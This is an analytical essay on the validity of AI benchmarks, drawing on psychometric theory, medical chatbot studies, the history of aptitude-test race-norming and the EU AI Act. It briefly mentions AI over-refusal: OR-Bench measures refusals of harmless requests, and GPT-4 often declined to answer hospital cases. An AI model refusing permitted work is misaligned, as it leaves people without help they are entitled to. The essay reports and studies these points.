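In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of ability and 39 of safety. They labeled each benchmark "reasoning", "knowledge", "refusal", "bias" or the like, based mostly on what its makers said it measured, and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. No benchmark had been validated well enough to serve as a standard for the others, so they compared whole groups of benchmarks.

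They first dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the middle one. On the other four, rankings depended on whether models followed the required answer format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions were to reply with a single word, although 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions had two-word answers, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

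Among the remaining 48, ability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. The average correlation was 0.29 lower for the safety benchmarks, and many correlations were close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text. The benchmarks aren't necessarily bad, since those with the same label may measure different things. Of the two labelled "privacy", one compares a model's judgments of what is private with people's, and the other checks whether the model reveals email addresses. A model could easily do well on one and badly on the other, so reporting either score as a measure of privacy in general would be a mistake.

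Ability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because apart from summarization, those with different labels agreed as closely as those with the same label. The rankings therefore gave no evidence that "reasoning" and "knowledge" were separate abilities. Desai and colleagues checked this on individual answers with a simple form of item response theory. They measured how much better they could predict a model's answers on two benchmarks by estimating a separate ability for each instead of one for both. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. The gain was larger for two reasoning benchmarks, at 0.016, so the labels did not match a real division in the answers.

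Desai and colleagues also found strong method effects. They tested whether benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal agreed more when they were labeled as measuring the same concept or when they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that had to match a key, and free answers scored by an AI judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. However, AI judges scored all the other refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning benchmarks, so the effects of format and concept are hard to separate.

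The results for bias are clearer. Several benchmarks give separate scores for gender bias and race bias. If each were a general tendency, a model's gender score on one benchmark should resemble its gender score on another, but it was much closer to the race score on the same benchmark. The average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

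### What a wrong answer on BBQ means

BBQ is supposed to measure social bias, but Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results more similar to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. The average strength of the correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). They tested for this because an earlier factor analysis by Burnell and colleagues had found that BBQ accuracy was associated with reasoning.

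In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the text gives no information about strength. A model may choose John because of a stereotype, or because it failed to detect that the information was missing.

An invented case shows how accuracy can mix up the two causes. Model A reasons badly but has no prejudice. It gets 40 of 100 such questions wrong, picking the man in 20 and the woman in 20. Model B reasons well and gets only ten wrong, but it picks the stereotyped answer in all ten. Model B therefore has an accuracy of 90 per cent and model A only 60, even though model B is the prejudiced one. BBQ's separate bias score would reveal the difference because it counts which way the errors lean, but developers more often report accuracy. BBQ was the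 only bias benchmark that Desai and colleagues found in the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Knowledge can affect a fairness score in a similar way. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 from facts that include race, sex and education, and it scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may predict larger gaps and so look less fair. Scores on this benchmark were negatively related to knowledge, and this relation was stronger than their relation to other measures of bias. Whether such a model is unfair depends on the use. A historian would want accurate predictions about groups, but a bank should not let race affect its loan decisions.

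Some benchmarks keep their original classification under this method. For example, OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, agreed much better with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any group of ability benchmarks.

### Models as a sample

Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise the correlations between all sorts of benchmarks. Kearns points out that models improve predictably with size, data and computing power, and that human populations have no such scaling laws. The closest human parallel might be a sample of children aged five to fifteen. Their reading and arithmetic scores would correlate very highly because older children are better at both, but that wouldn't show that the two are the same skill.

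Researchers can allow for this with a partial correlation, which estimates how two scores x and y are related among test-takers with the same general ability g:

r(xy, given g) = (r_xy − r_xg r_yg) / √[(1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)]

Suppose two reasoning benchmarks correlate 0.85 with each other, a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark correlate 0.80, and every benchmark correlates 0.90 with general ability. Controlling for general ability gives partial correlations of 0.04/0.19, or about 0.21, for the two reasoning benchmarks and −0.01/0.19, or about −0.05, for the mixed pair. The gap between the pairs grows from 0.05 to about 0.26. But the correction also magnifies small errors in the original correlations, and if reasoning is a large part of general ability, it removes some of the reasoning that the benchmarks are meant to measure. Desai and colleagues leave this analysis to future work.

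They add that the parts of some useful measures need not correlate. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up five different signs of health. A safety score could reasonably work the same way, and then weak correlations between its parts would not be a flaw.

A harder problem is that the comparison covers only 53 models. If 1,000 unrelated people take two tests and their scores correlate 0.50, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.45 to 0.55. With 53 people, it runs from 0.27 to 0.68. The models also came from only 31 families, such as Llama 3 or Gemma 2, whose members share much of their design and training. If the members of each family were exact copies, the interval would run from 0.18 to 0.73, as it would for 31 people. The actual interval is somewhere between these two, though models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, which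 may widen it.

Models also go out of date quickly. The sample includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, and none of the strongest models of late 2026. Psychologists can expect next year's twelve-year-olds to be much like this year's, but a new way of training models could change which abilities are correlated.

Desai and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole families of models instead of single models, so that near-copies didn't count as independent evidence. They also repeated the analysis separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, and eight of their nine main results held in both halves. They published all the answers, so the maker of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which group the benchmark resembles. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* proposes applying Campbell and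 Fiske's rules to correlations between estimated attributes instead of raw scores. For years, more elaborate statistical versions had often failed to reach a solution.

Benchmark makers could also write every question in several formats, which psychologists rarely manage to do. Testing both reasoning and refusal by multiple choice and by free answers would give them a proper multitrait-multimethod matrix and show how format affects a single model's scores. This would not increase the number of models compared, but it would remove much of the doubt about what the existing correlations mean.

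### Does a claim about reasoning need a network?

Freiesleben argues that evaluators should decide which correlations to expect before they write any questions. Nobody can yet meet Borsboom's causal standard for anything as broad as reasoning in a language model. Messick and Kane do not set a causal standard, but Freiesleben thinks they offer little help in working out what reasoning is. Researchers can use Cronbach and Meehl's network to define reasoning by its relations to other abilities, without first settling whether it is real.

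Freiesleben sets out four steps. Researchers begin with a network, such as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which he suggests. This theory has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. They then build a benchmark for each reasoning task, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism, and check it against other benchmarks of the same task. Next they combine the tasks into a reasoning score and check whether its correlations with other abilities match the theory's predictions. In his example, the score should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the predictions fail, they revise the benchmarks or the network and try again.

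This is much better than adding up scores on some puzzles and calling the total "reasoning". Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have enough known relations to identify them. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks contained few relations because it is difficult to test the same people on many things, whereas running another benchmark on the same models is easy. This only partly answers the objection, because more benchmarks add correlations to the network, but each correlation still depends on a few dozen related models.

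The predictions in the example are also rather weak. Most ability benchmarks correlate with one another, so a reasoning score would probably rise with working memory even if it mainly measured knowledge. The prediction that reasoning is independent of emotional intelligence is easier to refute, but it might fail only because stronger models are better at both. A more useful network would predict which correlations remain, and how large they are, after controlling for general ability.

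Freiesleben's third step doesn't separate traits from methods either. If all the reasoning and memory benchmarks were multiple choice, their scores could agree because of the format, and the network would appear to be confirmed. Trochim says in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that Campbell and Fiske developed their matrix partly because the network came without a practical procedure.

Freiesleben admits that no simple rule determines whether a failed prediction counts against the test or the theory. He also accepts that changing the network changes what "reasoning" means. Two laboratories could each adjust their own network until it fit the data, then report different things and both call them "reasoning". They can reduce this risk by publishing their predictions in advance and testing any revision on new models, much as Cronbach and Meehl demanded new data for a revised theory.

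The contrast with Messick seems exaggerated. Messick treated convergent and discriminant evidence as basic to validation, and described the consequences of testing as part of the construct's network. Kane also thought that theoretical constructs usually need such a network. Freiesleben adds a sensible order of work for broad claims. A firm that only wants to know whether a model can sort its invoices doesn't need a theory of reasoning and can compare the score with results on real invoices.

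### Outcomes as criteria

When an outcome can serve as a criterion, researchers can collect concurrent or predictive evidence. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire about symptoms. One study collected concurrent evidence by comparing teenagers' scores with diagnoses made at about the same time. Another collected predictive evidence by checking whether answers to the question on suicide predicted later attempts.

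Concurrent studies are quicker than predictive ones, but they can mislead about future performance. If an employer tests its present staff, long experience may have raised both their scores and their performance, so the correlation is weak evidence about applicants without experience. A concurrent study of an AI model might use last year's cases, while a predictive study would track the model in use, as the cases change and people adapt to its answers.

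Under either design, an unreliable criterion makes the test look worse than it is. If chance errors in the two measures are unrelated, the observed correlation is

r_observed = r_true √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

If the true correlation is 0.50, the test's reliability is 0.90 and the reliability of supervisors' ratings is only 0.50, the employer will observe a correlation of about 0.34. Averaging several supervisors' ratings would bring the observed correlation closer to 0.50 without changing the test.

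Other faults make a test look better than it is. Messick mentions "contaminated" criteria, which are outcomes affected by irrelevant influences. This is different from finding benchmark questions in training data. In a study of trainee clinical psychologists that Campbell and Fiske analysed, teammates' ratings of the trainees' assertiveness correlated 0.71 with staff ratings but only 0.46 with the trainees' own. The staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving theirs, so some of the agreement may have come from copying. Campbell and Fiske thought this influence was probably small, but could not rule it out. Similarly, a chatbot's diagnoses could look more accurate than they are if doctors read them before writing down the "correct" ones.

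### From a medical examination to real patients

MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. Each question describes a patient and asks, for example, what the diagnosis is. Alaa and colleagues tested whether MedQA scores predict performance on real cases. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten notes in a hospital's records where a doctor had recorded that answer in the assessment and plan. They then gave the models these cases without answer options. The last column below gives each model's accuracy on the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly.

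| Model | MedQA (%) | Hospital cases (%) | Cases matched to correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 75 | 36 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 |

The last column is only somewhat higher than the column before it, and for GPT-4 the two are almost the same. If a correct answer showed that the model could use the same knowledge on a patient, the last column would be close to 100. Alaa and colleagues describe the relation between the two sets of scores as modest, but the correlation between the first two columns is −0.06. With only seven models, this estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, and leaving out GPT-4 changes it to 0.18.

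The hospital cases are an imperfect criterion. Two patients who receive the same drug may have little else in common, so the cases may not have matched the questions well. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital cases, which could reflect caution as much as ignorance. The study also treats the doctor's recorded decision as correct. MedQA's questions are disproportionately about diagnosis rather than treatment, and their short descriptions leave out the irrelevant detail found in real notes. The result is a good reason not to assume that examination scores predict performance in hospital work, but it doesn't show how poorly they predict it.

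Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run such comparisons on their own records and publish only the results, so no patient data leaves the hospital. Developers could then choose the benchmarks that worked best in hospitals like those they want to serve. This would help with the small number of cases and sites, but every hospital would still need a sound way to match questions to patients.

A chatbot for the public needs a different criterion, because an untrained person has to describe the problem and act on the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study in which 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical situations. They chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama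 3 and Command R+ respectively, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each situation, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions.

Given the full written description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and chose the best action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the best action about as often as the chatbot users but was significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did.

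The conversations show where the models' knowledge was lost. A relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of them, depending on the model, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

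Bean and colleagues then scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the people with AI-simulated patients, but these got better results than real people and predicted real people's results only weakly.

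The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. The three models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But gaps in the models' medical knowledge did not hold these users back, so a higher MedQA score alone would be poor evidence that a newer chatbot helps people more.

*Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* reports that five public chatbots gave 110 answers to questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery in May 2026, and 107 of those answers got the highest mark for agreement with medical guidelines. Because nearly every answer got the highest mark, the marks can't show which chatbot is better. The answers were also hard to read, and the study did not test what patients would do with them. A health service that wants to offer one of these chatbots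 to the public would have to run a trial like Bean's with the current model and its own patients.

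## Judging the consequences of using the score

Even if a medical chatbot did well in a trial with real patients, the health service would still have to monitor its effects after adopting it. Some people might get help sooner, while others might put off seeing a doctor. Messick's consequential aspect of validity covers these effects.

### When bad effects count against validity

In his 1995 article, Messick held that a test's bad social effects count against its validity only if they come from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. He left other bad effects to social policy. Many people mistakenly think he held that a test with bad social effects is invalid.

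He also rejected the idea of a separate "consequential validity", because he saw consequences as part of the evidence about what scores mean. Suppose a publisher hires proofreaders using a test of carefulness, and the new staff miss more errors than the old. This is bad for the publisher, but it also suggests that the test measures something other than carefulness, perhaps speed. Messick placed both intended and unintended effects in the construct's nomological network, so a tester who finds an unexpected effect may have to revise the theory of what the scores mean.

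The misreport is still common. Kinnear, St-Onge and colleagues (2024), in *Validity in the Next Era of Assessment*, credit Messick with the term "consequential validity". They also propose that an assessment decision is not valid if it worsens inequity for learners or patients. This proposal goes well beyond Messick, who would first ask whether a fault in the assessment had caused the inequity.

Messick's wording partly explains the confusion. In the same article, he describes validity as a summary of the evidence and the actual and potential consequences, and asks whether the consequences fit with "other social values", so a reader could easily conclude that every bad consequence lowers validity. The two statements are compatible if testers must examine all the important effects but count against validity only those caused by a fault in the test.

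### What a label adds to a number

The consequential aspect also covers value implications. If a person solves 30 of 50 puzzles, the score is a fact about puzzles. When people call it a measure of intelligence, they tend to assume that the attribute is stable, that it matters in most of life, and that more of it is better. Messick named intelligence, competence, creativity and extraversion as constructs with debatable value implications, which the evidence about a particular test may not support. Evidence can show whether the attribute is stable, but not how much it is worth. A plainer label such as "puzzle-solving" would make people less likely to assume that the attribute is valuable.

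The label "safety" does the same for a benchmark of AI models. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and its developer reports a safety score of 95 per cent. The label suggests that refusing is most of what safety involves and that the model is nearly safe enough. But if people sent it a million such requests and the rate held, it would answer 50,000 of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers contain. Fifty thousand rude jokes might do less harm than one set of usable instructions for a biological weapon, but the percentage counts every failure equally.

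### The General Aptitude Test Battery

"Aptitude" is another such label, since it suggests potential as well as current ability. The US Employment Service used the word in the name of its General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of cognitive, perceptual and motor tests that it supplied to state job offices. Gottfredson recounts in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* that by 1980 the Service had concluded that the battery could help predict performance in almost every job. The Service wanted the offices to refer applicants to employers in order of score.

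Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. Employers who hired strictly by score would have hired few applicants from either group and risked a lawsuit. A 1971 Supreme Court ruling required an employer whose test produced racial imbalance to show that the test was related to the job.

The Service therefore introduced within-group scoring, which ranked applicants only against others in their own group. For one family of skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became a percentile of 79 for a Black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group. The Justice Department threatened to sue, and in 1986 the two agencies agreed that the Service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences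 had reviewed it.

The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the committee's 1989 report, gives the battery's average validity as 0.30 after statistical corrections, with values between 0.20 and 0.40 for about 90 per cent of jobs. Gottfredson argues that the committee corrected too little and so understated the validity.

Another chapter, the National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, compares how well test scores correlated with job performance for Black and nonminority workers in 72 studies. The average uncorrected correlation was 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for nonminority workers. The committee was worried that the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less in a quarter of the studies. But the studies had only about 87 Black workers each, so even if the true correlation had been 0.12 in every job, chance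 alone would have put a quarter of the results below about 0.05. The low average is therefore a better reason for concern than the variation between studies.

A lower correlation does not show that the test underestimates a group. To check whether it did, the committee used a single equation to predict everyone's performance from their scores. The equation slightly overestimated Black workers' performance, typically by 0.05 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the score.

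Performance here mostly meant supervisors' ratings, which might be biased. In earlier research that the committee cites, white supervisors rated the average white worker above 64 per cent of Black workers, and Black supervisors rated the average Black worker above 67 per cent of white workers. Another review found that race correlated about equally with ratings (0.20) and with objective measures such as output and accidents (0.21), so biased ratings are unlikely to explain the whole difference. These studies don't show why the groups differed.

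### How errors fall on the lower-scoring group

With a validity of 0.3, a gap of one standard deviation in scores predicts a gap of only 0.3 standard deviations in performance. Someone at the 16th percentile on the test, one standard deviation below average, is expected to perform at about the 38th percentile.

An invented example shows how this affects selection. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and the second group's average score is one standard deviation lower. The validity is 0.3, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups, and scores and performance follow the bell curve. The employer accepts everyone who scores above the first group's average. A "good" worker is one who would perform better than the first group's average performance. The last column shows the results if the employer first adds one standard deviation to every score in the second group, which has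 the same effect as within-group scoring.

| | First group | Second group, raw scores | Second group, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers who apply | 500 | 382 | 382 |
| Good workers accepted | 298 | 90 | 237 |
| Good workers rejected | 202 | 292 | 145 |
| Other workers accepted | 202 | 69 | 263 |

When the employer selects on raw scores, it sees little sign of unfairness, because about 60 per cent of the people accepted from the first group turn out to be good workers, and about 57 per cent of those accepted from the second. But the employer rejects 40 per cent of the good workers in the first group and about three quarters of those in the second. Good workers with low scores are rejected in both groups, but the second group has more low scorers.

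The adjustment makes the rejection rates for good workers nearly equal, but it also raises the number of workers accepted from the second group who are not good from 69 to 263. Fewer than half of those accepted from this group are then good. If the number of jobs is fixed, the employer would also have to turn away some applicants from the first group. The committee points out that the two kinds of fairness can both hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups do not differ.

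Real data show the same pattern. In a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters, 11 of the 71 good white carpenters failed the test, compared with 8 of the 16 good Black carpenters. Gottfredson estimates that adjusting the scores would have reduced the number of good Black carpenters who failed from 8 to 2, but raised the number of poor ones who passed from 5 to 17.

The committee recommended keeping some adjustment. It calculated that if offices referred the top fifth of white applicants by raw score, they would refer only about 4 per cent of minority applicants. Within-group scoring would remove this difference and lower the correlation between scores and performance only from 0.22 to 0.20. The committee judged that the errors of a weak test should not fall mainly on groups that discrimination had already harmed.

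Gottfredson replies that this was a political preference presented as science. She adds that the adjustment would help the highest-scoring Black applicants first, although the committee had justified it by pointing to able workers whom the test wrongly rejected. She also complains that the committee gave no weight to the applicants who would lose their places.

That complaint is not quite fair to the committee's alternative plan. Under that plan, offices would refer everyone who qualified by either raw or adjusted score, and employers would make the final choice. Employers would see each applicant's percentile within a named group and estimated chance of performing above average.

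Congress settled the legal question in 1991 by forbidding employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, 2011). Gottfredson reports that the committee's idea of fairness had entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When this became public, the sponsors of the next bill accepted the ban.

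### Which effects concern validity?

On Messick's rule, the high rejection rate for good Black workers counts against validity only as far as a fault in the test caused it. One possible fault is construct underrepresentation. The National Academies' *Developing New Norms* notes that the battery ignores other abilities that matter at work, including emotional and motivational ones. Suppose an employer adds a second measure, such as dependability, that also has a validity of 0.3, is unrelated to the first and shows no group difference. With equal weights, the validity of the total rises to

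(0.3 + 0.3)/√2 ≈ 0.42

and the gap between the groups falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71 standard deviations. The employer would predict performance better and wrongly reject fewer good workers from the lower-scoring group. Part of the original harm would then have come from what the test left out. Gottfredson agrees that such measures can help in some jobs, but expects little from them in the most intellectually demanding ones.

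Another possible fault is construct-irrelevant variance. In one part of the battery, people had six minutes to decide whether the two names in each of 150 pairs were the same. The National Academies report that the average was just under 47 right answers, with a standard deviation of 17. If wrong answers carried no penalty, someone who worked through 47 pairs correctly and then marked the other 103 at random would gain about 51 points, or three standard deviations. That gain would come from knowing a trick, not from quick and accurate perception. If one group were more likely to know the trick, part of the score gap would be a validity problem, though the possibility of guessing doesn't show that this happened.

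Within-group scoring raised its own validity problem. For another job family, a percentile of 70 meant a raw score of 283 for a Black applicant and 327 for a white applicant. An employer who assumed the two applicants were equally likely to do well would have misinterpreted the scores. Naming the comparison group would have prevented much of this.

The remaining questions are largely about policy. If one group does worse on a relevant skill because its members went to poorer schools, a good test will show the difference, but what to do about the schools is a policy decision. The arithmetic also doesn't determine how many poor hires an employer should accept to avoid rejecting one good worker. Gottfredson is right that the committee made a value judgement. But employers who rank people by raw score also make one, because they accept that a larger share of good workers will be rejected in one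 group than in the other.

### Do consequences belong in validity?

In 1997, four specialists debated this question in one issue of a measurement journal. James Popham and William Mehrens agreed that testers should study consequences, but wanted to reserve "validity" for the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores. On their view, the finding on validity is that the battery's scores predict performance modestly and do not underestimate Black workers, while the rejection of workers is a separate matter for employers and Congress.

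This usefully prevents people from calling a measurement inaccurate merely because they dislike its results. A researcher could still treat unequal results as a reason to look for bias. But the Employment Service had to decide whether to rank applicants by score, and a finding about accuracy could not settle that.

Lorrie Shepard took the other side. She had argued in an earlier review that validation should begin with what a testing practice claims to achieve, because testers who first study what the scores mean and leave consequences until last, as Messick's framework encourages, tend never to reach the consequences. Her example was a test that schools used to decide which children should wait a year before ordinary kindergarten. As with the remedial reading class, the important question is whether the placement helps the children. Studies had found no academic benefit from the extra year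 and some emotional harm, but people did not treat these findings as relevant to the test's validity.

The Service claimed that ranking applicants by their scores on the aptitude battery would raise productivity. Someone following Shepard would compare ranking with alternatives, such as brief training for low scorers. She cites Cronbach's point that rejecting people by test score may be unfair to them and unwise for the employer if a little training can make the predictions wrong. This comparison bears directly on the Service's decision, but even if ranking proved more productive, the comparison would not show whether the gain justified rejecting so many good Black workers.

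Robert Linn argued, more practically, that people would be most likely to study consequences if these counted as a central part of validation. But Kinnear and colleagues cite three reviews of assessment in the health professions in which only 5 to 20 per cent of studies reported evidence about consequences. The share might have been even lower if validity had excluded consequences, but including them has not been enough to make such evidence common.

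Gregory Cizek proposed in 2012 that testers answer separately what the scores mean and whether a use of them is justified. He argued that the two kinds of evidence cannot be combined into one judgement, because good effects do not make up for scores that mean something other than what was intended. The 1989 report comes close to this, with one chapter on prediction and another on referral. Separating the two makes it easier to see where the committee moved from findings to values.

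The missing abilities are harder to place in Cizek's plan. They matter a great deal if a score means that someone will do a job well, as employers need it to, but not if it means only that the person did well on certain cognitive, perceptual and motor tests. The intended use therefore affects which interpretation the tester has to defend.

Anita Hubley and Bruno Zumbo think that many specialists have misunderstood Messick. They read him as concerned with the intended effects and unintended side effects of legitimate uses, and with how those effects bear on what scores mean. An employer who used the aptitude battery to judge honesty would be misusing it, so the resulting harm would not count against the Service's interpretation. Unequal rejection, however, results from the use the Service intended. It gives testers a reason to check whether a score means the same thing in both groups, as the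 committee did with its prediction equation.

This reading fits Messick's rule well and corrects the idea that he condemned every test with unequal results. But he also wanted to know how well a test serves its purpose. If ranking applicants by score did not improve hiring at all, that would count against the practice even if the scores meant the same thing for everyone.

### How benchmarks affect AI research

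An AI benchmark can affect many people besides those who choose a model by its score. Developers may train models to do well on it, and researchers may choose projects because progress will show up in the scores. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that this harms less powerful researchers and users, and may hold back the field. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, and apply four of the five forms of oppression she described:

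- Exploitation: many researchers work to raise scores, but large companies are best placed to turn the gains into products and influence.
- Marginalisation: researchers without much computing power, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition.
- Powerlessness: the public has to take scores on trust, and most researchers compete on terms they did not set.
- Cultural imperialism: one group's view of what is true or offensive becomes the standard for everyone.

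Branford and Kraft think the harm comes mainly from ordinary conduct, such as citing well-known benchmarks, and they do not accuse most researchers of wrongdoing. They think powerful companies bear more of the responsibility because those companies could change the system. They want communities to lead more evaluations, with room for dissent, and regulators to support repeated tests for particular uses.

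Some of the facts behind this argument are well supported. An analysis co-written by Kraft found that several of the 20 question-answering benchmarks it examined contained too many questions about men and Western places. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the company used different models for different benchmarks to improve Llama 4's reported results. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to be created, and kept this secret until it released its o3 model. Only a verbal agreement prevented the company from training on the problems. This was a serious conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that OpenAI broke the agreement.

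Branford and Kraft support their larger claims mostly with argument, and present no new data showing that benchmarks made models more biased, drove researchers out of neglected areas or slowed the field. Small laboratories may struggle mainly because training large models is expensive. A public benchmark could help them, since a little-known group can use it to show that its model is good. Without one, buyers might rely even more on reputation. Branford and Kraft also claim that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders. That is too strong, since a flawed benchmark may still rank models correctly, as ImageNet did.

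A comparison over time could test some of these claims. Suppose researchers introduce a prominent benchmark for Swahili but not for Hausa. Over two years, on a separate test, models' average accuracy rises from 50 to 70 per cent in Swahili and from 48 to 62 per cent in Hausa. The estimated effect of the benchmark is

(70 − 50) − (62 − 48) = 6 percentage points

if the two languages would otherwise have improved equally. Scores on the new benchmark itself could not show this, because developers might have trained on similar questions without making their models better at Swahili.

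Messick's rule also helps separate Branford and Kraft's complaints. A test of "world knowledge" whose questions are mostly about Western countries underrepresents its construct. If a Kenyan publisher chooses a poor model because of it, the harm counts against the validity of interpreting the score as a measure of world knowledge. If a small laboratory can't afford to train a competitive model, it would still be at a disadvantage with a perfect benchmark, so the remedy would have to be something like public funding for computing.

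### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

Benchmarks can also affect a developer's legal duties. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose AI model has "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators may assess with benchmarks and other tools. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's benchmark results, size, training data, computing power, types of input and output, and number of users. The developer of a designated model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

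Branford and Kraft discuss only Article 15, which covers high-risk systems such as some hiring software. They write that it requires benchmarking and determines whether a system may enter the market. The article itself requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and provides for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. It doesn't make a particular benchmark score the condition for selling a system.

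Under Article 51, if a model scored highly because it had memorised the answers, the Commission might overestimate its abilities and impose unnecessary duties. A weak scaffold could make a dangerous model look harmless. Both errors would be failures of validity, but the burden of regulating a model that really was dangerous would be a matter of policy.

Classification also gives developers a reason to want low scores, even though they want high ones for marketing. A developer near the cutoff could give its model every useful tool for a public leaderboard and very few for the regulator. The computing threshold limits the benefit of this, because a model above it falls under the presumption whatever its score. For a model below the computing threshold, the Commission would need to know how hard the developer had tried to get a good result.

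## Reaching an overall judgement

A validator who has gathered evidence on all six aspects of validity has to reach one judgement from different kinds of evidence. The Commission faces the same difficulty when it classifies a model under the AI Act using a benchmark score, a figure for computing power and a count of users. Messick offered no formula for combining the evidence. He wanted an argument that the evidence supports the preferred interpretation and undercuts plausible rivals.

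### Which evidence can make up for which

One kind of evidence can make up for a lack of another when both support the same inference. Suppose too few students enter calculus each year for the college to correlate their algebra scores with their calculus grades. The college can instead compare the test with the weekly calculus exercises, and ask lecturers which algebra mistakes cause students to fail. Even a carefully run study showing that students get similar scores on two different days could not replace this evidence, because it does not address whether the test shows readiness for calculus. Cook and Hatala (2016) likewise argue in *Validation of educational assessments* that plenty of evidence of reliability does not remove the need for evidence about content, relations with other measures or consequences.

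The inferences in Kane's chain cannot stand in for one another, because the decision depends on all of them. If the college is 90 per cent confident in each of the four, and its doubts are unrelated, its confidence in the whole chain is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If a test user is only 40 per cent confident that the placement helps students, their confidence in the overall argument would be 40 per cent even if they were certain of the other three inferences.

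Cook and Hatala give a medical example of a chain that breaks at its last link. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is reliable, and its results are strongly associated with prostate cancer. But many men without cancer have high results, which lead to anxiety and unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers doctors find often doesn't help the patient. More proof of the test's reliability would not have solved these problems, and Cook and Hatala reported in 2016 that because of them the test was no longer widely recommended for screening.

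### What to study first

Kane's advice to start with the weakest assumptions helps only if the written argument includes them. Messick pointed out that the argument may be incomplete or misdirected, and that rival arguments suggest different priorities. He therefore cited four criteria from Cronbach for choosing a study: how uncertain people are beforehand, how much information the study would yield, how much it would cost, and how much it would help people agree.

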